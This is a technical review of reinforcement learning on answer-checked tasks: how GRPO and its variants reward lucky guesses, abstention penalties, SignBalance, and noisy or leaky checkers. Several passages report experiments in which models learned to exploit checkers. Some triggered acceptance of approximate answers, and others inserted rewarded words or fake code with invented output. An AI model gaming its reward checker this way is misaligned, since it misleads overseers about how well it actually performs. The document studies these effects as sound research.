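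In GRPO, the penalty c has no effect on the update. If a fraction p of the group is right, a right response scores (1 + c)(1 − p) above the group's mean. The standard deviation is (1 + c)√(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it cancels the factor 1 + c and leaves an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). In the earlier example of two right responses out of eight, the advantages are +1.73 for right responses and −0.58 for wrong ones, whether the penalty is zero, a third or 100. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for any two reward values.

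Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation, so the factor 1 + c remains. With the examiner's penalty, this factor equals k/(k − 1), which is 2 for a yes-or-no question and 1.11 for a question with ten options. The penalty would therefore give the most guessable questions the largest updates.

### Letting the model abstain

The penalty starts to matter when the model can decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −c and "I don't know" 0. If the model's answer is right with probability q, answering earns q − c(1 − q) on average. This is greater than zero when

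q > c/(1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 makes it worthwhile above 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. They point out that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice.

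Reasoning models behave as if they had learned to guess rather than abstain. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 factual questions unanswered, while its reasoning-trained successor DeepSeek-R1 left only 81. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and they still typically abstained less than 1% of the time.

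Letting a model abstain could, in principle, separate lucky guesses from sound reasoning on the same question. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts could answer on that attempt and abstain on the other nine, so almost all the reward would go to sound reasoning. This works only if the model can tell, by the end of an attempt, whether it is guessing.

The examiner's penalty is too small to produce this behaviour. With c = 1/(k − 1), the threshold is 1/k, so a blind guess breaks even and a model that can rule out one option should answer. The penalty must be at least 1 to deter a model that has narrowed four options down to two.

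Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested this on four-option medical questions with "I don't know" as a fifth choice. They gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. The table converts their settings to equivalent penalties with abstention at zero, which GRPO treats in the same way:

| Penalty | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
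|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 1.86 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

Both models abstained on about 7% of questions before training. Training with the examiner's penalty of a third eliminated these abstentions. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. The method did not work on open-ended mathematics, where the Granite model almost never abstained before training, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce.

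Mohamadi and colleagues ran a larger experiment with Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25,600 four-option medical questions and tested it on 4,183 others:

| Penalty | Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered | Right when answered | Right out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% | 31.9% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 75.5% | 15.9% |
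| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% |

Each penalised model was more accurate on the questions it answered than its threshold required, but it also lost many right answers by abstaining. On the questions that the penalty-1 model usually declined, the unpenalised model was right 37.6% of the time. That is below the unpenalised model's overall accuracy, so the abstentions were partly well chosen, but well above the 25% expected from random guessing.

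These experiments show that a reward can make a model guess less often, but not that the model reasons better as a result. He and colleagues provide the closest evidence, because they also measured accuracy when a model trained to abstain had to answer everything. Abstention training made almost no difference to this accuracy. Their four-billion-parameter model scored 57.40%, against 58.18% after ordinary training, and their 30-billion-parameter model scored 64.14%, against 63.97%. However, their training data were mathematics problems and factual questions without answer options, so there were probably fewer lucky guesses to remove.

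### How abstention training fails

GRPO's normalisation can cancel the size of the penalty even when the model may abstain. If six of eight responses are wrong and two abstain, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 whatever the penalty. The size matters only in groups that contain right, wrong and abstaining responses. If two responses are right, four are wrong and two abstain, a third of the answers are right. Each abstention then gets an advantage of −0.15 with a penalty of a third and +0.30 with a penalty of 1, consistent with their thresholds of 25% and 50%.

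He and colleagues found that such mixed groups were rare and became rarer during training. They wanted one model to follow any accuracy target given in the prompt, so they stopped dividing by the standard deviation and gradually scaled down the largest penalties. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. When they restored the division, the target made almost no difference.

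Normalisation can also move the threshold. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that abstains so often that a group of G responses contains at most one answer. After normalisation, that answer gets +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty. The model is therefore trained as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%. A developer who chose the examiner's penalty for four-option questions would want the model to answer when it is 40% confident, but GRPO would train it to abstain.

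More seriously, the model can learn to abstain on everything. Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, with a penalty large enough that answering all of them would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to below 0.01, although the model was still right on 94% to 97% of these questions when forced to answer. The collapse did not occur when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so the penalties on those questions had caused the model to abstain everywhere. This experiment used an update without normalisation, so dropping the standard deviation doesn't prevent the problem. A seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

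The collapse can happen only if the model's average accuracy is below the threshold. With the examiner's penalty, the model would have to do worse than chance, so a collapse is unlikely, but that penalty also produces hardly any abstention. Penalties large enough to discourage informed guesses make a collapse more likely. When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty to 10, their model abstained on 99.6% of the medical questions.

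Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer, but also report its confidence h, a number between 0 and 1. In their experiments, the reward was

2Y + 1 − (Y − h)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term is the Brier score, a standard measure that makes honest confidence the best report. Under this rule, a right answer earns 1 + 2h more than a wrong one. The difference is 3 for a fully confident answer and 1.5 for a guess with an honest confidence of 25%, so admitted guesses still earn something, but less.

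Normalisation could cancel this difference too. If every response in a group reports 25%, the group again has only two reward values, and GRPO gives the lucky guesses their usual advantage. Che and colleagues avoided this by training without the division. Their smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, though ordinary training might also have improved it.

### The weight on a rare success

Wang and colleagues keep the reward unchanged and remove the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes. In a group of G responses, let n⁺ be the number of right responses and n⁻ the number of wrong ones. The fraction of right responses, p, is n⁺/G, so the advantage of a right response, √((1 − p)/p), equals √(n⁻/n⁺), and that of a wrong response is −√(n⁺/n⁻).

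In a group of 16 responses, a single correct response gets a weight of √15, or about 3.87, while each of eight correct responses gets a weight of 1. This weighting is useful on open-ended problems, where a rare success probably reflects rare good reasoning. On a four-option question, random guessing would produce four successes on average, so a group with only one has done worse than chance, yet its one success gets the largest weight.

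That extreme case, exactly one success in a group, would occur in only about 5% of groups when the model picks blindly among four options. With a chance rate of 5%, it would occur in 37% of groups, so the largest weights should fall on lucky guesses more often when the answer space is moderately large.

The weight per response also overstates the effect on the whole update. The right responses in a group have a combined weight of √(n⁺n⁻), which is 3.87 for one success, 6.93 for four and 8 for eight. The right responses in a typical group of blind guesses therefore have a larger combined weight than those in a group with one lucky success.

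### SignBalance

Wang and colleagues build their replacement, SignBalance, in three steps:

1. Normalise right and wrong responses separately, using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards within each class.
2. Discard these magnitudes and give every right response +c and every wrong one −c, where c is now a fixed scale, set to 1 in the experiments.
3. Multiply the weight on wrong responses by n⁺/n⁻, so that the two sides of the group balance again.

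The final formula is

right: +c

wrong: −c × n⁺/n⁻

Training treats the ratio as a constant when it computes the gradient. In a group of 16, the two rules give these advantages:

| Right responses | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong | SignBalance, right | SignBalance, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +1 | −0.07 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1 | −0.33 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1 | −3 |
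| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +1 | −15 |

The new weights are independent of the group's make-up only for right responses, although the paper describes them as independent in general. A single wrong response among 16 gets a weight of −15, almost four times its weight under GRPO.

With c = 1, SignBalance is GRPO's advantage multiplied by √(n⁺/n⁻). All responses to a question share this factor, so a correct guess still gets the same advantage as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning in the same group. The rule only gives less weight to questions the model usually gets wrong and more to those it usually gets right. The advantage for a rare success on a hard open-ended problem also drops from 3.87 to 1, even if the model derived the answer. A developer who knows which questions are guessable could limit the rule to those, but Wang and colleagues applied it to all questions.

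### How strong the results are

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH and tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions:

| Method | Average of eight tests | MATH-500 | SAT-Math | AQuA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.02% | 48.40% | 59.38% | 31.89% | 6.02% |
| GRPO | 34.24% | 56.60% | 65.62% | 29.53% | 6.02% |
| Dr. GRPO | 34.23% | 55.60% | 68.75% | 25.98% | 7.23% |
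| DAPO | 36.27% | 55.40% | 71.88% | 36.22% | 7.23% |
| SignBalance, step 2 only | 35.09% | 51.80% | 71.88% | 29.92% | 9.64% |
| SignBalance | 36.61% | 53.60% | 71.88% | 35.43% | 10.84% |

SignBalance beat GRPO by 2.37 points on average, but most of the gain comes from a few questions. The paper doesn't state the test sizes, but these scores fit 64 questions for SAT-Math, 254 for AQuA and 83 for AMC. The gains over GRPO would then be 4, 15 and 4 questions, which together account for about 90% of the improvement in the average because each test counts equally whatever its size. On MATH-500, SignBalance got 15 fewer of the 500 questions right than GRPO. Neither the AQuA gain nor the MATH-500 loss is large enough to rule out chance.

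Wang and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by its average on the same eight tests. Late in the GRPO run, scores on the three multiple-choice tests varied between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 2.69 points, so the best checkpoint's score is partly due to luck. They reply that SignBalance stayed ahead through most of training. This makes a single lucky checkpoint a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show how much a second run would differ. Tu and colleagues warn that scores from single runs on small benchmarks are unstable.

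The comparison with DAPO casts doubt on the proposed explanation. DAPO keeps GRPO's weights on rare successes but changes the limits on each update and the choice of groups. It matched SignBalance on SAT-Math, got two more questions right on AQuA, and got three fewer right on AMC. Those three AMC questions account for more than SignBalance's entire 0.34-point lead in the average. Dr. GRPO roughly halves the extra weight that a lone success gets relative to a success in an evenly split group, but its average was no better than GRPO's.

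The tests of the separate steps support the same conclusion. Step 2 already gives all right responses equal weight, but it raised the average by only 0.85 points over GRPO. The other 1.52 points came with step 3, which makes the weight on wrong responses depend on the group's make-up again. The result for step 1 is hard to interpret because all right responses have the same reward, as do all wrong ones, so normalising within each class should give every response an advantage of zero. The paper still reports clear learning with this step alone, so its code probably differs from the formula.

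At a larger scale, a three-billion-parameter model averaged 43.78% when trained with SignBalance and 42.80% with GRPO. SignBalance also led the other training methods on seven of eight tests. Most of those tests were open-ended, so better resistance to guessing does not obviously explain the gain. Wang and colleagues also trained a search agent, which can reach a right answer through useless searches. Its average was 1.36 points higher than the best published alternative's, but the alternatives differed in more than their update rules.

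None of the mathematics experiments used multiple-choice questions for training, so the models could not have been rewarded for guessing the right letter. More than half of MATH's answers do have short forms that Wang and colleagues consider guessable. The AMC test also seems to have had no options, since the untrained model scored only 6%, while random guessing among the competition's usual five options would score 20%.

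Wang and colleagues' example of the harm doesn't fit the guessing explanation well. When asked for the largest factor of 54,321 other than itself, the GRPO-trained model correctly derived 18,107 but chose option B, which was 121. The model trained with SignBalance chose the right letter. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to a shortcut in choosing letters, but the model had no letters to choose from in MATH. The error is also the opposite of a lucky guess, since the model reasoned correctly and then chose the wrong answer.

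## Do rewarded guesses mislead training or average out?

The remedies described so far are based on the assumption that rewarded guesses do lasting harm. Wang and colleagues, for instance, designed SignBalance because they believe that GRPO leads a policy to imitate lucky guesses instead of reasoning. A developer who leaves the data alone could argue that training suppresses several unlucky guesses for every lucky one it reinforces, so guessing as a habit should get no net reinforcement.

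### A theorem about the average update

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this reply. They divide the responses to a question into those with sound reasoning, meaning accurate and complete, and those with flawed reasoning. Let p_c be the share of sound responses, α the probability that a sound response ends in the right answer, and β the same probability for a flawed one. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages are

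sound: (1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ

flawed: −p_c(α − β)/σ

The first is positive and the second negative whenever α is greater than β. Lucky guesses raise β, which moves both numbers closer to zero but doesn't change their signs. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily increases the share of sound responses, even though the checker doesn't evaluate the reasoning.

The proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, a property called logical coherence. It also assumes that each group has mixed rewards and is large enough for their mean and standard deviation to be stable. Group size matters little for whether a kind of reasoning gets a positive or negative advantage on average. The advantages in each group add up to zero, and right responses never get a negative one. So if a model samples its responses independently, the kind that is right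 more often gets a positive advantage on average, even in a group of two.

Suppose a question has four options, 20% of responses reason soundly and are always right, and the rest guess at random. The mean reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Before the division by σ, a sound response gets an advantage of +0.6. A flawed response gets +0.6 a quarter of the time and −0.4 otherwise, which averages −0.15. The average update therefore favours sound reasoning, even though half of all rewarded responses are lucky guesses.

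Without the options, the mean reward would be 0.2, and sound and flawed responses would get +0.8 and −0.2. The options therefore reduce the difference between them from 1 to 0.75, a 25% drop that becomes 39% once GRPO divides by σ. On this view, guessing slows training but doesn't misdirect it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, describes the same scaling for random errors in general, with the learning signal proportional to the rate at which the checker accepts right responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If sound responses are always right, blind guessing leaves 50% of the signal for a yes-or-no question, 75% with four options and 90% with ten.

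The theorem compares sound responses with the average flawed one, so some flawed methods can still gain. Suppose that on the same question, 20% of responses reason soundly, 20% rule out two weak options and choose between the other two, and 60% pick blindly. The mean reward is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45. Flawed responses as a whole are right 31% of the time, which is below the mean, as the theorem requires. But those that eliminate options average 0.05 above the mean, so training reinforces elimination as well as sound reasoning.

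That advantage turns negative once the mean reward passes 0.5, which happens if sound responses become common enough. If the model can't learn to solve the question, training keeps favoring elimination over blind picks. Weak distractors, which Guo and colleagues replace, could therefore do more harm than blind guessing. Wen and colleagues acknowledge, as a related exception, that a bias from pre-training may happen to produce right answers and that training could then reinforce the bias.

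### Grading the reasoning itself

Wen and colleagues also tested whether reasoning improves in practice. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training with DAPO, the GRPO variant from the SignBalance comparison. The common measure pass@K counts a question as solved if at least one of K responses has the right answer. With a large K, the original model catches up with the DAPO-trained one, so some researchers had concluded that training adds no new reasoning ability. Wen and colleagues counted a question as solved only if at least one response had both the right answer and sound reasoning. An eight-billion-parameter model judged each response three times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases themselves.

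By this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions, even with 1,024 responses per question. The untrained model had often been right by luck. One AIME problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The untrained model assumed that the rhombus had to be a square, placed the wrong point on the curve, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

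The researchers then repeated the DAPO training, which took more than two weeks on 32 GPUs. The share of correct answers reached through sound reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising, on both easy and hard questions. This is the best direct evidence for leaving the data as it is, because reasoning improved even though the reward covered only final answers.

However, the training problems all had integer answers, so the run didn't test the theorem at a chance rate of 25%. The trained model also showed little or no advantage on three other mathematics tests, perhaps because two of them were too easy and the third contained many physics questions. The judge was derived from DeepSeek-R1, so it may have been biased towards the long, explicit reasoning that reinforcement learning tends to produce.

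Flawed reasoning also persisted where, according to the theorem, training can do little to remove it. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those responses still contained errors. When flawed reasoning usually reaches the right answer, α − β is close to zero. A group in which every response is right also produces no update. On the hard questions, the share of right answers rose faster than the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

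Other studies that looked at the reasoning disagree. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, found that ordinary training raised average accuracy on five benchmarks but did not change the share of responses that were both correct and consistent with their own reasoning. That share was 47.4%, against 54.7% when the reward also ranked the reasoning of correct responses. But *Correlation or Causation* (2025) found that the answers of a three-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on mathematics came to depend more on its written reasoning, including on three logic tests outside the training data. Neither study varied how guessable the training answers were.

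### Questions the model can't solve

The theorem's guarantee is weakest on hard questions, where few responses are sound, because a flawed response's average penalty is proportional to the share of sound responses. The values in the table are calculated from the formula, not measured in training. They assume blind picks among four options and 16 responses per group, and are shown before dividing by σ.

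| Sound responses | Average push on sound | Average push on flawed | Lucky share of rewarded responses | Groups with mixed rewards, four options | Groups with mixed rewards, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.38 | −0.38 | 20% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 20% | +0.60 | −0.15 | 50% | 100% | 97% |
| 5% | +0.71 | −0.04 | 83% | 99.6% | 56% |
| 1% | +0.74 | −0.01 | 96% | 99% | 15% |
| 0% | none sampled | 0 | 100% | 99% | 0% |

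If every response has flawed reasoning, the average advantage is zero, but individual lucky guesses still get large advantages. The open-ended version of the question produces no update, while the four-option version produces one 99% of the time, and that update carries no information about how to reason.

The trade-off is clearest when 1% of responses are sound. The open-ended question produces no update 85% of the time, but every update it does produce reinforces a sound response. The four-option version almost always produces an update, but about 85% of its groups contain no sound response.

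Whether this noise matters depends on how fast it averages out. Suppose half of all responses have an irrelevant habit, such as opening with a particular phrase. In a step with 32 questions and 16 responses each, the average advantages of responses with and without the habit would typically differ by about 0.09 through luck alone. The accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a real difference accumulates in proportion to the number of steps, so real differences eventually exceed the noise.

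Unfortunately, small exploitable differences also accumulate. A habit that raises the success rate of guesses from 25% to 26% gains about 0.023 per step, and its accumulated effect would exceed the typical noise after about 15 steps. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the habit's frequency is fixed and the responses are independent. But it suggests that averaging protects much better against blind picks than against guesses that exploit an answer prior or weak distractors.

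### Failed attempts and instant guesses

A model can start working through a problem, but it can't guarantee that its reasoning will be sound. The theorem groups failed careful attempts with instant guesses, but these are different behaviours, and training can favour one over the other.

If a failed attempt ends in a blind pick, its expected reward is the same as an instant guess's, which is −0.15 in the first example. 500 words of mostly correct algebra with one slip then get no more reward on average than a response of just the letter C. Attempting the problem has a higher expected reward than guessing only because some attempts succeed.

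Tempting wrong options can reverse even that advantage. Suppose careful work solves a question 10% of the time, and when it fails, it still picks the right letter only 10% of the time because common mistakes lead to the other options. Its average reward is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, less than the 0.25 from picking at random. GRPO would reinforce the successful attempts but also penalise the much more common failures, including the opening lines that both share. With these numbers, careful work earns more than guessing only if it solves the question more than one time in six, whereas in the open-ended version any success rate above zero is enough.

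This calculation is consistent with the theorem, since sound responses still get a positive advantage, but it shows why that may not be enough to make the model attempt the problem. It could also help explain the early answers in *Med-RLVR*, although no one has tested this. Stronger distractors reduce lucky successes, but the calculation suggests they can also make honest attempts at hard questions less rewarding than random picks. However, Guo and colleagues saw longer responses with the strongest distractors, so this effect can't have dominated in their experiments.

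### Reasoning that the model doesn't use

The most direct evidence on guessing comes from the comparisons of training formats described earlier. For example, Aggarwal and colleagues found that multiple-choice training gave the worst results on every test. Most other experiments are relevant only by analogy, because they weaken the link between reward and reasoning in some way other than guessing.

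Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, with a reward based only on the answer. They measured the reasoning's causal importance by cutting it off at successive points and checking how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. They measured its sufficiency by removing the answer from the text and giving the rest to a second model, with and without the question. If the second model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning contained enough information on its own.

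Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model had practically settled on its answer before it began to write. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, this worked at least as well as training with reasoning, with final accuracy about five points higher on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning did better by 18 points.

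This contradicts a broad reading of the theorem, that rewarding right answers is enough to produce good reasoning. It is weaker evidence about lucky guesses, because Yu and colleagues prioritized tasks with more than two possible answers. One of the tasks with little useful reasoning asks for the matrix that results from a series of operations, which a model is very unlikely to guess. The model had presumably learned to compute such answers without writing out the steps. So an answer-only reward can fail to improve reasoning even when lucky guesses are very rare, and making answers harder to guess won't always fix that.

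The model tended to end training with useful reasoning on tasks where it had started with it. On eight tasks where it hadn't, the researchers first trained it to imitate up to 512 worked explanations from a stronger model, without the final answers. Reinforcement learning then raised both measures, and accuracy reached between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of explanations, compared with about 30% without any. This is consistent with the formula, since training can only reinforce sound responses that the model already samples.

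### Random errors and exploitable ones

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately made the checker accept some wrong answers. The models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. When the checker accepted a random 20% of wrong answers, training took longer but ended at a similar level. Blind guesses among five options would also succeed 20% of the time, so this is close to a direct test of whether guesses average out. The result supports that claim for questions the model can already solve some of the time.

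Errors that the models could learn to trigger had very different effects. In one run, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the true value. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly everything, and true accuracy stopped improving at a lower level. Accepting errors on only one side of the true value did more damage than accepting them on both sides, even though fewer wrong answers passed at the start. Multiple-choice arithmetic can reward estimates similarly. In the five-option question from Luong and colleagues about the area of a rhombus, for example, a model that picks the option nearest its estimate is correct whenever that estimate is closer to 198 than to the other four options.

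In other runs, any response containing a particular word earned the reward. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off early. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code with an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded behaviour is at first and how often it occurs with correct answers. A behaviour that occurs with wrong answers can cause a collapse if it is common at first, but tends to die out if it is rare.

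Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that an error's effect depends mostly on whether the model can find and repeat it, rather than on how often it occurs. They also report that Egashira's models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Blind guessing among four options works even less often, a quarter of the time, so it is unlikely to cause a complete collapse. A plateau seems more plausible, particularly if the model can estimate the answer or eliminate options.

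Random errors aren't always harmless, though. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for some questions throughout training. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.85% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so researchers may have overestimated how well models in general tolerate such errors.

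### Leaky tests for code

Lucky success occurs naturally in code, because a wrong program can pass a small set of tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixed the main hypotheses and methods in advance and compared two rewards for training a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks. One reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 harder tests per task. Zhang trained the model five times with each reward, for 400 steps per run.

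The leaky tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points, but the resulting models did almost as well on new tasks as models trained with the harder tests. The gap was 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75, which is within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the harder tests found that 47.57% were wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as faults in the harder tests.

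The share of false passes didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang interprets this to mean that training with leaky tests leaves existing mistakes uncorrected but doesn't teach the model to exploit the tests. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. The result fits the view that lucky successes mostly inflate the measured reward.

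This comparison is the most careful of the experiments on checker errors, but it doesn't rule out harm. The models improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new tasks from the same collection, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a quarter or more of the gain. Genuinely wrong programs made up less than a tenth of the rewarded responses, compared with half in the four-option example. Writing a wrong program that passes three tests also usually requires getting much of the task right, whereas a model can guess the right letter without working out any of the answer.

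In 11.9% of groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program had failed the harder tests, so the whole positive update went to those programs, much as it would in a group where only lucky guesses were rewarded. An exploratory analysis found a larger gap, 1.60 points, on new tasks whose original tests were leaky. But five tasks accounted for most of that gap, and it didn't clearly appear in the other model families.

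### Training on random rewards

When a model can only guess on a four-option question, its reward is nearly random, because each response has a 25% chance of earning 1 regardless of its reasoning. The correct letter stays the same, however, so a model that sees the question many times might memorise it, which it couldn't do with fully random rewards. Experiments with random rewards still show what can happen when training consists only of such noise.

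In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded each response with a probability of 50%, regardless of its answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when the researchers rewarded correct answers. Probabilities of 0.1%, 30% and 70% led to similar gains at different speeds. But Llama and OLMo models mostly stagnated or got worse.

Shao and colleagues linked the gains to the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in Python code without running it. Its responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Under every spurious reward, the share with code rose from about 65% to roughly 90% or more. The researchers suggested that clipping, GRPO's limit on how far each update can move the policy, favours behaviour that is already common. If so, noise would strengthen a model's existing habits, whether or not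 they are good.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed the simpler explanation that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's rate fell to zero on a benchmark released after the model. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, rewarding correct answers produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement. Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from the model adapting to a prompt format that had lowered its initial score.

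Later work suggests that contamination isn't the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping and attributes the gains to model strength, because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) found in a simplified setting that the effect depends on the training prompts.

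In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model, on generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have memorised. The version saved at the end of main pre-training started at 2.5%. Rewarding right answers added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. A version saved shortly afterwards, once pre-training had moved on to more selective data, started at 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of that gain, reaching between 59.0% and 77.5%.

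The researchers prove that such a reward carries no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already has and information in the prompt. In one test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% when they removed that too.

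For guessable questions, the variation in results matters more than the best scores. Across twelve versions of OLMo-2 from the later stage of pre-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Updates that average to zero can therefore greatly raise or lower a model's score, which weakens the claim that guesses on unsolvable questions cancel out. These experiments used only random rewards, so they don't show how much such guesses matter when most of the training data rewards real solutions.

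The results also make it harder to interpret good scores after training on guessable questions. A model might improve because it learned something from the questions, or because almost any training would have brought out the same ability. A run with random rewards on the same questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies isolates the effect of lucky rewards on multiple-choice questions. Comparing training with and without options also changes what the model sees, and the comparisons that do this often change the questions or the difficulty as well. A better experiment would train copies of one model on the same newly generated problems under four conditions:

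1. The questions have no options, and only right answers earn a reward.
2. The questions have no options, but a random quarter of wrong answers also earn a reward.
3. The questions have four options, and the right letter earns a reward.
4. The questions have four options, but the right letter earns a reward only if the reasoning is sound.

The difference between the first two conditions would measure the harm from random noise, which Egashira and colleagues have already estimated for arithmetic. The difference between the last two would measure the harm from rewarding lucky guesses while the options stay visible. Comparing the first condition with the fourth would show how the options affect learning when lucky guesses earn no reward.

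Generated arithmetic or logic problems would suit this experiment best, because a program could check every step and the fourth condition wouldn't depend on a language model's judgement. The experiment should include problems that the model initially solves 20%, 1% and 0% of the time, since the theorem predicts very different amounts of useful signal for each. It should also vary the strength of the wrong options, use more than one model family, and repeat each condition at least five times, because the random-reward runs varied so much. The final tests should have no answer options and should grade the reasoning as well as the answers.

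If rewarded guesses only slow learning, the third condition should catch up with the fourth after more training. If they mislead the model, the third condition should level off at a lower score, or the model's reasoning should stop improving while its reward keeps rising.

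## How guessable are short numeric answers?

Removing the multiple-choice questions from a mathematics set leaves mostly problems whose answers are numbers or expressions. In the September 2026 paper that proposed SignBalance, Wang and colleagues argue that many of these answers are still guessable. They sorted the MATH training problems by the form of the reference answer and estimated how often a random answer of that form would be right. They called a form bounded if this chance was at least 0.5%. Of the 7,399 problems with a readable answer, 55.95% have a bounded form.

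| Form of the answer | Problems | Share | Chance that a random answer of this form is right | Expected lucky answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 1,806 | 24.41% | 4.76% | 86 |
| Other integer from −100 to 100 | 1,701 | 22.99% | 0.50% | 8 |
| Simple fraction | 556 | 7.51% | 1.00% | 6 |
| One of a few listed options | 46 | 0.62% | 20.00% | 9 |
| Percentage | 31 | 0.42% | 0.99% | under 1 |
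| All bounded forms | 4,140 | 55.95% | 2.6% | about 110 |
| Expressions, larger integers and other forms | 3,259 | 44.05% | 0% | 0 |

The last column multiplies the number of problems by the paper's own chance rates, for one guess per problem.

### What a blind guess earns on MATH

A model that recognised the form of every answer and then guessed at random would get about 110 problems right, or 1.5% of the set. Even on the bounded problems, it would be right only 2.6% of the time, about a tenth of the rate for random guessing on a four-option question.

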